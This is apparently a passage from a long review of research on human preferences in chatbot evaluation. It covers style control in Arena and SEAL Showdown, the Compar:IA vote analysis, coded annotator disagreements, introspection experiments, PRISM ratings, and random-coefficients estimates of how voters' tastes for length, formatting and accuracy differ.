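Style control remains part of Arena's text ranking. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena has logged all changes to its method since July 2025. Up to late October 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* contains one entry about style, from August 2025. In that entry, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for its web search leaderboard because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Arena still published both a raw and a style-controlled text ranking in July 2026. In May 2026, it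 used the same technique to control for two biases unrelated to style, adding terms for the response shown on the left and for a chatbot from the same company as the earlier turns of the conversation.

### SEAL Showdown

A second leaderboard showed the same average preference among people already in a conversation. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the training-data supplier Scale AI, describes a chat application that occasionally offers users a second response from another model. Users may pick either response or rate both as good or both as bad. Scale AI controls for differences in token count, number of formatted elements and loading time.

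Responses won 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing response, and 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer. These rates reflect both length and model strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote some of the longest responses and also ranked first without any controls. With all three controls, it fell to fourth and GPT-5 Chat ranked first. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text, and their scores rose when Scale AI controlled for formatting.

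Users also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Loading time isn't a property of the text, so its positive coefficient is a warning that a variable can predict votes in these regressions without being something voters want.

### The Compar:IA study

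In *What Wins a Vote?*, the most detailed analysis of this kind, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes with a clear winner from Compar:IA, a leaderboard that the French government launched in October 2024. They reconstructed each response as it stood when the person voted, since 11% of conversations continued afterwards.

The main regression for formatting covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. A joint regression adds length, three measures of readability, two of vocabulary and two of sentence length. It covers the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. The table shows how the odds of winning change with a difference of one standard deviation in each measure, with the models' identities held fixed.

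| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These are changes in odds, which look larger than the corresponding changes in probability. Between equally strong models, an increase of 19.0% in the odds raises the win rate from 50% to 54.3%, and an increase of 11.0% raises it to 52.6%. In the last column, the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero.

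The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. The estimate for bold text alone includes the effects of the headers, lists and extra length that usually accompany it. The joint regression uses fewer votes, but that does not explain the drop, because the estimate for bold text on those same votes is +20.4% when the regression includes only formatting.

To measure vocabulary variety, the researchers took every run of about 50 consecutive words, divided the number of different words by the total, and averaged the results. A single ratio for the whole text would fall as answers got longer, but this measure is almost unrelated to length. The effect of vocabulary variety, +16.8%, changed little when they restricted the data to randomly chosen pairs of models. It was still +13.3% when they ignored capitalised words, a rough way to leave out names. The effect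 could still reflect technical or topic-specific vocabulary. A response that names the exact legal procedure has a more varied vocabulary than one that keeps repeating "the process", and also tells the reader more. This effect, the largest positive one in the joint regression, is therefore hard to classify as style or substance.

Much of the raw pattern comes from differences between models. Without the terms for model identity, the joint estimates are +29.1% for bold text and +32.3% for vocabulary variety. These estimates include the effects of the models' other strengths, because the models that win most often also tend to use more formatting and more varied words.

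The effect of bold text varies with the number of turns, the subject and the task. In the joint regression, it is +15.8% when people vote after one turn and +3.1% when they vote after several. The effect of vocabulary variety changes less, from +16.2% to +13.7%. One explanation Zilinskas and colleagues offer is that visible structure matters most when voters have little else to judge by. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. In regressions that include only formatting, the estimate for bold text ranges from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government. For translation tasks it is −11.8%, but there are too few votes to rule out zero.

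The regression with formatting and model identity matched 63.5% of the votes used to fit it, and adding length and language raised that only to 64.2%. But the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, because many models have similar scores and a small correction can reorder them. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

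To test whether adjusting for formatting makes rankings better reflect what models can do, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven capability benchmarks. With the adjustment, the correlation was slightly lower on all seven, though none of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. On the broadest benchmark, an index from the research group Epoch AI, the correlation went from 0.717 to 0.703 across 38 models. Compar:IA's live leaderboard seems to suggest that adjustment does help. In July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, which is closer to what many observers would expect. However, the Epoch AI index doesn't include GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium, so it can't be used to check those changes. There is no evidence here that adjusted rankings measure capability better, and only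 weak evidence that they do not. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

### When length means completeness

The main objection to style control is that a longer answer may win because it covers more, in which case the length coefficient includes the effect of completeness.

Suppose, as an invented example, that voters care only about completeness, with a weight of 0.5 per standard deviation, and that completeness rises by half a standard deviation for each extra standard deviation of length. A regression that includes length but not completeness will give length a coefficient of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is almost exactly Arena's figure, even though these voters don't care about length itself. Controlling for length would then penalise models for giving fuller answers.

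LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better. Singhal and colleagues likewise wrote that rewarding length may be legitimate. In the Compar:IA data, a one-standard-deviation increase in length raises the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. This could be because short answers often leave out something useful, or because people simply prefer answers of medium length.

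A preference for formatting is similarly ambiguous, since headings and bold text can make a complicated answer easier to use. The experiment in which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed only the formatting shows that reward models favour some formatting for its own sake. They also trained a reward model with a separate score for formatting, then discarded that score. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 54.5%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. However, they had removed the benchmark pairs in which only one response used bold text or lists, so the test could not detect any loss on those pairs, where formatting might have carried useful information.

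Researchers could settle the question for people directly by showing them the same answer with and without formatting, or with and without padding that adds no information, and recording which they choose. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments in 2026. Until someone runs them, we can say only that the preference for formatting is probably partly about style, and that the preference for length could be mostly about style or mostly about substance.

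### One coefficient for everybody

All of these regressions estimate a single coefficient for each feature. Arena's length coefficient of 0.2381 applies equally to voters who prefer long answers and voters who prefer short ones. It measures the average preference and doesn't show how much annotators differ. The Compar:IA estimates for different subjects and tasks have the same limitation, because they average over everyone who asked about politics or wanted a translation.

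Arena's emoji coefficient of −0.0039, for example, could arise because no voter cared about emoji or because half liked them and half disliked them equally. Fradkin and colleagues let the coefficient differ by person and found a wide spread, which favours the second explanation.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) makes the same criticism of rankings that average over all users, and computes separate rankings for 115 active Arena voters. This requires many votes from each person and a record of who cast them. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers, and about 60% of SEAL Showdown participants have made three comparisons or fewer.

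## What annotators disagree about, by hand coding and in their own words

Observing disagreement directly requires several people to judge the same pair, but public datasets usually contained one judgment per pair or a combined verdict. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the Community Alignment team) obtained the separate judgments behind two datasets, read a sample of the disagreements and sorted them by cause.

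### How often annotators disagree

MultiPref contains 10,461 preference pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models that uses the same data, two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. They picked a response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

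A pair counted as a disagreement if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples set aside for testing, 42% of the MultiPref disagreements and 47% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements had a significant preference on both sides.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. Suppose all annotators have the same tastes, and each picks the response they prefer 90% of the time. Four annotators would all agree with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 66%, so they would disagree on 34% of pairs. Three would disagree on 27%. This calculation leaves out ties and slight preferences, but it shows that occasional slips could produce a disagreement rate close to the observed one. To separate slips from lasting differences in taste, researchers would need the same person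 to judge the same pair twice.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed ten categories of disagreement by reading 100 random examples from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new disagreements from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories in the same way. The table gives an example of each category and the share of disagreements that received that label.

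| Group | Category | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
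| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Safety | Rejecting physical discipline for pets or listing acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Capabilities | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | One reply complies, one refuses | A request for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
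| Refusal | Both replies refuse | Two objections to a question about why Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the replies | Two different algorithms for one problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common label in both datasets. Longer answers win more often on average, but annotators still disagree about how much detail they want.

The coders agreed moderately well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of labels counted as a match, and 0.68 and 0.62 with credit for partial matches. The samples were small, and with 100 disagreements, the margin of error on the 38% for verbosity is about ten percentage points either way.

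### Recounting the labels

The percentages add up to 161 in MultiPref and 162 in HelpSteer2 because one disagreement can have several labels. The four style labels make up 82 of the 161 points in MultiPref (38 + 20 + 14 + 10), or 51% of all labels, and 108 of the 162 points in HelpSteer2, or 67%.

The table gives only limits on the share of disagreements that involve style at all, because a disagreement can have more than one style label. For MultiPref, the share would be 38% if every disagreement with a style label also had the verbosity label, and 82% if none had more than one style label. For HelpSteer2, the limits are 44% and 100%.

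The share of labels attributed to style also depends on which categories count as style. Complexity is about how much technical depth a reply offers, and changing the depth often changes what the reply says. Aesthetic taste is about creative writing, where the wording is much of what the user asked for. Even verbosity, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues define it, includes the number of explanations and examples.

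| Labels counted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Style: all four style labels | 51% | 67% |
| Style: verbosity and format only | 36% | 47% |
| Style: format only | 12% | 20% |
| Values: all four refusal labels | 28% | 5% |
| Values: safety refusals only, each refusal counted once | 12% | 0% |

The last two rows differ because the refusal categories overlap. Safety and capabilities are reasons for refusing, and the other two categories record whether one reply refused or both did. A pair of replies can get both kinds of label, so adding all four categories counts it twice. The final row drops the two categories about who refused, and also capabilities, because being unable to do a task is not a matter of values. That leaves 16 of 136 points in MultiPref.

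Refusals are common in MultiPref partly because some of its prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to test whether models are harmless. The coded disagreements from HelpSteer2 include no safety refusals. The proportion of value labels therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models' replies.

### What the categories leave out

The scheme has no category for moral or political outlook apart from refusals. If someone asks whether to move back in with their parents, one reply might stress family duty and the other independence. A coder could file the pair under an unclear request, or under verbosity if one reply is longer, but not under values. Some of the refusals in the table contain such disagreements. In the pair about pets, the replies take different moral positions on physical discipline. In the pair about Latinos, one reply rejects the premise and the other says that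 any group can experience both privilege and oppression.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built the categories from the disagreements they read, so the gap may only mean that they found few open clashes of outlook. Most prompts in both datasets are general requests from real chatbot users, so the coding shows why people disagree about ordinary replies, which rarely differ in outlook.

Coders also see only the texts, not why annotators chose them. An annotator who chose the 356-word reply about necklaces may have wanted one piece of advice in it, but a coder is likely to record verbosity because the difference in length is obvious. This probably inflates the share of disagreements coded as style.

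Coders also can't detect annotator carelessness from the text. The errors category covers mistakes in the replies, not mistakes by annotators, and a coder can nearly always find some difference between two replies that might explain a disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. The labels show that taste could explain the disagreements, but not that the same annotators would make the same choices again.

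### Which prompts divide people most

Counting labels also gives mild and strong disagreements equal weight. Another experiment in *Diverging Preferences* suggests that the strong ones may have different causes. The researchers trained reward models to predict how high annotators' scores for a response will be and how much they will vary. The best one, trained on HelpSteer2, predicts the probability of each of the five possible scores. Given one pair that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, it identified the divisive pair 65% of the time, while standard reward models did no better than guessing.

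The researchers then applied this model to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They ranked the prompts by how likely the replies were to receive both the lowest and the highest score, and read the top 50. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused. Another 8 were unclear.

Refusals may therefore cause a small share of the disagreements but some of the strongest ones. The evidence is indirect, because the model predicted the disagreements and nobody collected new votes to confirm them. The ranking also favours prompts that produce extreme scores. Someone who wanted an answer can easily give a refusal a 1, while someone who thinks the request is dangerous gives it a 5. Differences in formatting seldom seem important enough to anyone to produce scores that far apart.

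### Annotators' written reasons

Asking annotators why they chose a response might reveal motives that coders can't see. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators directly compared pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and explained each choice in about 100 words. A language model then checked 6,618 of these explanations, one per pair, and found that 78% mentioned helpfulness, 61% correctness or completeness, 30% clarity, 24% length and 8% complexity. Only 6% mentioned tone, such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness.

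Correctness appears far more often here than errors do among the causes of disagreement. The two results are compatible because annotators who all notice the same mistake will all pick the other response, so correctness can decide many choices while causing few disagreements.

The explanations are a poor guide to what annotators would value without instructions. Annotators were instructed to judge first whether a response followed the request, then correctness, then formatting and clarity. They were also instructed to penalise unnecessary length and to pick the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the low figure for tone to these instructions. Annotators may have chosen by these criteria, or may only have written their explanations to fit them. The 6,618 explanations also come only from annotators who agreed with the overall verdict, so the dissenters'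 reasons are missing.

### How well people know their own reasons

People may also be mistaken about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position, and they talked instead about differences in quality that did not exist.

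In a related experiment by Wu, fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. On four trials, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object 91% of the time. One participant had chosen a response that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its specific and accurate information.

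The experiment shows that a fluent, specific explanation can be about a response the person did not choose, but not that people have no preferences between responses. Many of the choices were probably close, because Wu drew the pairs from a dataset on which the participants agreed with the original annotators only 56% of the time. The page also showed no second response for comparison, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch, for example by describing it in a questionnaire afterwards.

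People report what drove their choices much more accurately when the relevant features are in front of them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with nine attributes listed for each option. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and weights estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw the same choices judged the weights less accurately than the choosers did, so the choosers were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

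Someone comparing two chatbot replies does not get a list of each reply's attributes. They have to notice for themselves that one reply is longer or more cautious, and they may only form an impression that one is better.

### Surface cues and perceived qualities

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik originated and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955, describes how such impressions arise. Readers often can't observe a quality such as accuracy, so they infer it from visible cues. Someone who knows little about tax law can't check whether an answer about deductions is accurate, but can see that it is long, well organised and free of disclaimers. If they read length as a sign of knowledge, they will choose a long answer and sincerely explain that they wanted an informative one.

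Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used this model to compare what people say they want (stated preferences) with what their ratings reward (revealed preferences). They analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave to opening replies. Before chatting, the participants had rated how important it was for a model to reflect their values, be creative, write well, be factual, present several viewpoints, be safe and be helpful.

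Participants rated helpfulness the most important on average, at 90 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 14. They rated reflecting their own values the least important, at 54, with a standard deviation of 26, the largest of the seven qualities. People differ widely in how much they say they want a model to share their values. Helpfulness ratings may vary less partly because most were near the top of the scale, which left little room for variation.

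Chen, Zheng and Zhu computed twelve features of each reply. Seven were rough text measures of the surveyed qualities, such as the number of caution phrases for safety. The other five were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusal or disclaimer language. They then fitted the model

rating = α_c + β_1 x_1 + … + β_12 x_12 + μ_model + π_position + error.

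Each conversation has its own constant α_c, so the model compares only replies that the same person saw to the same prompt. The features x are measured in standard deviations, and the terms μ and π adjust for which language model wrote the reply and where the reply appeared on the screen.

Length had the largest weight. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, although PRISM had limited replies to about 50 words. Relevance to the prompt added 3.7 points, and lists and headings added 1.9. Refusal or disclaimer language lowered scores by 2.1 points, and caution phrases made almost no difference. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual, and replies with lists as more helpful. The lens model predicts this, but longer replies may actually contain more facts, so the pattern doesn't show whether length misled anyone.

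### Stated priorities and requests for shorter answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu found almost no link between how highly participants said they prioritized a quality and how much they rewarded it, when the quality was measured from the text. A participant who placed a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities gave its text measure only 0.08 points more weight on average, which is indistinguishable from zero.

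The link appeared when the researchers measured these qualities by other people's impressions. After each conversation, participants had rated how factual, safe or creative their favourite reply was. For each participant, the researchers averaged everyone else's ratings of each model. On this measure, the extra weight was 0.93 points. People who said they cared about factual answers tended to prefer models that others found factual. A text measure such as the density of numbers and names did not capture what they meant by "factual".

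Values are an exception. In the analysis that tested all the measures together, the extra weight for values was 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.29, so even other people's impressions showed no clear link. One likely reason is that averaging other people's impressions cannot work for values. A religious participant and a secular one may both want a model that shares their values, but they would want different models, and the average blurs that difference. The text measure, which compared each reply with the participant's self-description, was only weakly related to whether participants felt that a reply reflected their values.

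Participants' own explanations suggest that values mattered less in conversations on topics they picked themselves. When asked how much values had influenced their choice, they answered "not applicable" in 21% of these conversations, compared with 5% of those about their values and 7% of those about a controversial subject.

Comments about length were more informative than abstract priorities. Participants wrote open feedback after each conversation, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu searched it for requests for shorter or longer answers. They found at least one request for a shorter answer from 7% of participants and for a longer answer from 24%. These shares are too low, because the search found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified.

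People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less. Someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length an estimated 6.2 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, roughly canceling the average preference of 5.6. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only earlier conversations, so people were not simply explaining ratings they had already given. The relative importance people assigned to the seven qualities did not detectably predict how they weighted length. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that people report their weights well when the question names a concrete attribute.

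### How stable individual weights are

The ratings also show whether people's weights differ in a lasting way. Chen, Zheng and Zhu split a person's weight for a feature into three parts:

weight = average + personal deviation + deviation in this conversation.

The personal part stays the same across a participant's conversations, while the last part changes from one to the next. The table gives the average weight and the standard deviation of the personal part, both in rating points. The last column shows whether the personal part was still statistically significant after correcting for testing twelve features, in an analysis that adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings.

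| Feature | Average weight | Spread between people | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 4.39 | Yes |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | 3.43 | Yes |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 2.72 | Yes |
| Density of numbers and names | −0.51 | 2.42 | Yes |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 1.97 | Yes |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 1.90 | No |
| Similarity to self-description | 0.83 | 1.79 | No |
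| Viewpoint phrases | 0.65 | 1.37 | No |
| Caution phrases | 0.05 | 0.99 | No |
| Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.96 | No |
| Positive sentiment | 0.19 | 0.64 | No |
| Validation phrases | 0.09 | 0.14 | No |

If personal weights for length follow a bell curve, about 10% of participants prefer shorter replies. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates from Arena votes imply a similar share, 9%, despite different people, models and methods. For refusal language, the same calculation suggests that about 27% of participants rate replies containing it higher, other things being equal.

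Squaring the spreads gives a rough idea of how much each feature contributes to lasting disagreement. Length and lists account for 39% of the total and refusal language for 20%. These shares are approximate because the features are not independent, and they also depend on which features the researchers chose to measure. Eleven of the twelve features do not depend on the participant's outlook, and the twelfth, similarity to the self-description, captures values poorly. As a result, a lasting preference for religious or secular advice would barely show up in this table.

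For most features, weights varied at least as much across one person's conversations as between people. For length, the two spreads were equal. Lists and headings were the clearest exception, with almost no variation across a person's conversations, so the taste for formatting seems to be a stable but modest trait.

The evidence for stable personal differences is fairly strong for length. The test statistic was 103, while the largest value in data simulated without them was 8. But this evidence depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and a method with fewer assumptions gave estimates too imprecise to confirm the result.

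Estimating one person's weights is much harder. The researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately in each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with realistic personal differences gave correlations almost as low, because half of a typical participant's history is just three conversations with about four replies each. People can therefore differ consistently in how much they like long replies, even though six conversations are too few to show who likes them.

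### What personal information adds to prediction

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then tested whether personal information helps predict how someone will rank replies in a new conversation. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of reply pairs correctly. The table shows how the accuracy changed with each addition, in percentage points.

| Added to the shared model | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
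| Requests about length and comments on formatting or refusals | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Personal taste for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Personal weights for the features | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Stated priorities | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A more flexible shared model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

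The best personal information improved the prediction for about one pair in 770. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that could represent interactions between features helped more than eight times as much. Adding information can lower accuracy because the model has to learn how to use it, and with little data it partly learns noise.

Personal feature weights didn't help predict the rankings, but they slightly improved predictions of the exact ratings, so they contain some information. These results come from short histories of short replies from late 2023. Gains might be larger with more data per person, or with features that describe what a reply recommends as well as how it looks.

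## How much tastes for single features differ between people

Participants in PRISM differed in how much they liked long replies, but the replies were too short for many tables, links or headings. Arena votes cover a wider range of styles, since the average response there is 800 tokens long. Economists have analysed these votes in two studies, both using a random-coefficients model, which researchers also use to study how people choose between cars or breakfast cereals.

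### The random-coefficients model

Arena's style control gives each feature one weight for everybody, while a random-coefficients model gives each person their own weight on each feature. Like the formula from Movva and colleagues, the random-coefficients model assumes that these weights follow a bell curve, and the researcher estimates the curve's mean and spread.

Fradkin and colleagues fitted such a model to 115,396 votes on English-language prompts from mid-2024 and mid-2025, and kept another 12,921 votes for testing. In simplified form, a voter's score for a response is

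V = β_1 x_1 + … + β_13 x_13 − w · L(s) + δ.

The x terms are thirteen style features: length, numbered lists, bullet points, headers, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive and negative tone, and assertive and tentative wording. The β terms are the voter's weights on them. The accuracy score s runs from 0 to 10, L(s) is the average voter's loss from a response scoring below 10, and w is how much this voter cares about accuracy compared with the average voter. The last term, δ, covers whatever else makes a particular chatbot's responses better or worse. In the full model, voters also differ in their taste for three attributes of the chatbot: its benchmark score, how much text it can process at once, and whether it reasons at length before answering.

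Given a voter's weights, the logistic function gives the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers don't know these weights, so their software draws 256 sets from the assumed curves, computes the probability of the recorded vote under each set, and averages the results. It then adjusts the curves' means and spreads until the averaged probabilities fit the votes as closely as possible. Rejecting both responses is a third option with its own score, and a tie counts as half a vote for each response.

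### How single votes reveal a spread

Fradkin and colleagues treat every vote as if it came from a different person. They can still estimate how much people's tastes differ, because these differences affect win rates in a recognisable way.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one response is better than another by 1 point and wins 73% of the time when neither contains emoji. Half of all voters add 2 points for emoji and the other half subtract 2. If only the better response contains emoji, the first group picks it 95% of the time and the second group 27%, so it wins 61% of the time overall. If only the weaker response contains emoji, the two groups' rates swap and the overall rate is still 61%. The points for emoji average to zero across voters, but the disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%, whereas it would stay at 73% if nobody cared about emoji.

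The model estimates a large spread in tastes for a feature when other advantages have less effect on votes in pairs that differ in that feature. To test this, Fradkin and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 80,000 votes each, with known spreads and no repeat voters. For spreads above 0.25, the average estimates were within 5% of the true values. Estimates of spreads below 0.15 were much less reliable. For negative tone, the average estimate was 0.32 when the true spread was zero.

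However, real votes may not follow the model's assumptions as the simulated votes did. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena votes don't fit a single score per chatbot, and links the misfit to how similar the two answers are. If people find it harder to compare answers that look very different, emoji in one answer could pull the win rate towards 50% even if everyone felt the same about emoji. This difficulty might then appear in a random-coefficients model as a difference in taste.

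### Estimates for the style features

The table shows the main estimates. Each weight is for the presence of a feature, except for length, reading ease and bold text, where it is for a difference of one standard deviation. The last column follows from the mean and spread if the weights are normally distributed.

| Feature | Mean | Spread | Voters who prefer less of it, or none |
|---|---|---|---|
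| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Reading ease | 0.11 | 0.19 | 28% |
| Bold text | 0.06 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Tables | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Links | −0.06 | 1.5 | 52% |
| Assertive wording | −0.05 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Tentative wording | −0.10 | 0.30 | 63% |

Voters differ in their taste for tables more than the average suggests. A voter with average tastes picks a response with a table 54% of the time over an otherwise identical one without. But the spread in this preference across voters is nearly five times its mean, so 42% of voters prefer the response without the table. A voter one standard deviation above the mean would choose the table 72% of the time, and a voter one standard deviation below would choose it 35% of the time.

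For length, by contrast, the mean preference is larger than the spread between voters, so most voters prefer longer responses and differ mainly in how strongly they prefer them.

Fradkin and colleagues call the two kinds of wording assertive and tentative hedging. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), which uses the same labels, assertive responses use confident, directive phrases such as "You should do X", and tentative ones use qualifiers or disclaimers. On average, voters slightly prefer neutral wording to either, but many have the opposite taste. As with hedging in general, these tastes may concern tone or the strength of the claim.

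The estimated spreads for positive and negative tone are 0.05 and 0, but this is weak evidence that voters hardly differ in the tone they like. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.29, and the simulations showed that the method measures small spreads poorly. Caoui estimated spreads of 0.43 for positive tone and 0.42 for negative tone from the same two releases of Arena data.

Unlike Fradkin and colleagues, Caoui links votes by the same person, which should make tastes easier to identify. But the links add little, because the 2024 data contain only about two votes per voter, and the 2025 data identify voters only within a session, with an average of 1.2 votes each. The estimated spreads for tables (0.85) and emoji (1.18) are close to those in the table above. For length, the mean is 0.69 and the spread 1.10, which implies that 26% of voters prefer shorter answers, compared with 9% in Fradkin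 and colleagues' estimates. Caoui uses the number of tokens, whereas Fradkin and colleagues use its logarithm, which treats an increase from 100 to 200 tokens the same as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The estimated share of people who prefer shorter answers therefore depends partly on how length is measured.

### How much voters care about accuracy

To measure accuracy, Fradkin and colleagues had the language model GLM 5.2 score every response from 0 to 10 for factual correctness, ignoring style. One response scored 0 because it claimed to have watched a YouTube video and invented the time when a baseball player came up to bat. Another scored 5 because it gave the right dates for China's college entrance examination in two recent years but the wrong general rule. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, placed 81% of responses in the same broad band (0–3, 4–6 or 7–10). Of the responses that GLM 5.2 placed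 in the middle band, Claude Opus 4.8 placed only 46% there.

Accuracy matters more to the average voter than any style feature, but mainly when a response is badly wrong. A perfectly accurate response beats one that scores 7 for accuracy only 57% of the time, with everything else equal. A response that scores 7 beats one that scores 3 in 73% of cases. A response one standard deviation longer than another wins 60% of the time.

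Voters also differ widely in how much weight they put on accuracy. If the average weight is 1, the standard deviation is 0.81, and 16% of voters put no weight on it. The 16% figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, the model fits about equally well, and 10% of voters mildly prefer less accurate answers. A model with three groups of voters fits better than either. In that model, 35% put almost no weight on accuracy, 48% put about a fifth of the average weight on it, and 17% put 5.3 times the average weight on it.

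A voter who cares about the truth can still get a low weight on accuracy if they can't tell, for example, that an answer about tax law is wrong. Judge errors can also lower the weight, because a voter who correctly prefers an answer that the judge marked down will seem not to care about accuracy. The spread of 0.81 therefore probably combines differences in priorities and knowledge with measurement error. None of these is a difference in moral or political values, but accuracy is a matter of content, not style.

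### Differences between people and between prompts

A preference for length may depend on the request as much as on the person. Fradkin and colleagues summarise each prompt with three scores, chosen to predict which features the winning responses tend to have, and let the average weights vary with them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the second score raises the win rate of a longer response from 60% to 66%.

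Combining the effects of all three scores gives the standard deviation of a feature's average weight across prompts. For length it is about 0.31, almost the same as the spread of 0.30 between voters. For tables it is about 0.26, compared with 0.78 between voters, and for emoji about 0.03, compared with 0.99. Knowing the prompt therefore helps predict whether someone will want a long answer, but hardly helps predict whether they will want emoji.

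The result for length fits what Chen, Zheng and Zhu found in PRISM, where the weight on length varied as much across one person's conversations as between people. Caoui reports that the value of a chatbot's benchmark performance varies more between prompts than between people, while for formatting, readability and tone the differences between people are larger.

### Each feature's share of disagreement

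Links have the largest spread of any style feature, but only 4% of responses contain any. As the invented example with bullet points and religious advice showed, a feature contributes little to disagreement if few pairs differ in it. For features that can vary in amount as well as presence, the contribution is

contribution = spread² × average squared difference between the two responses.

If the two responses to a prompt are independent, exactly one of them has a link in 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of pairs, so links contribute 1.5² × 0.077 = 0.17. The spread in people's tastes for length is only a fifth as large, but nearly every pair differs in length. Length is measured in standard deviations, so the average squared difference between two independent responses is 2, and length contributes 0.30² × 2 = 0.18. The two features therefore create about the same amount of disagreement.

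The next table applies the formula to all the features. It is a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, not a result that Fradkin and colleagues report. The contributions are variances, measured in squared logits, where a logit is one unit of log odds.

| Feature | Spread² | Average squared difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Length | 0.090 | 2 | 0.18 |
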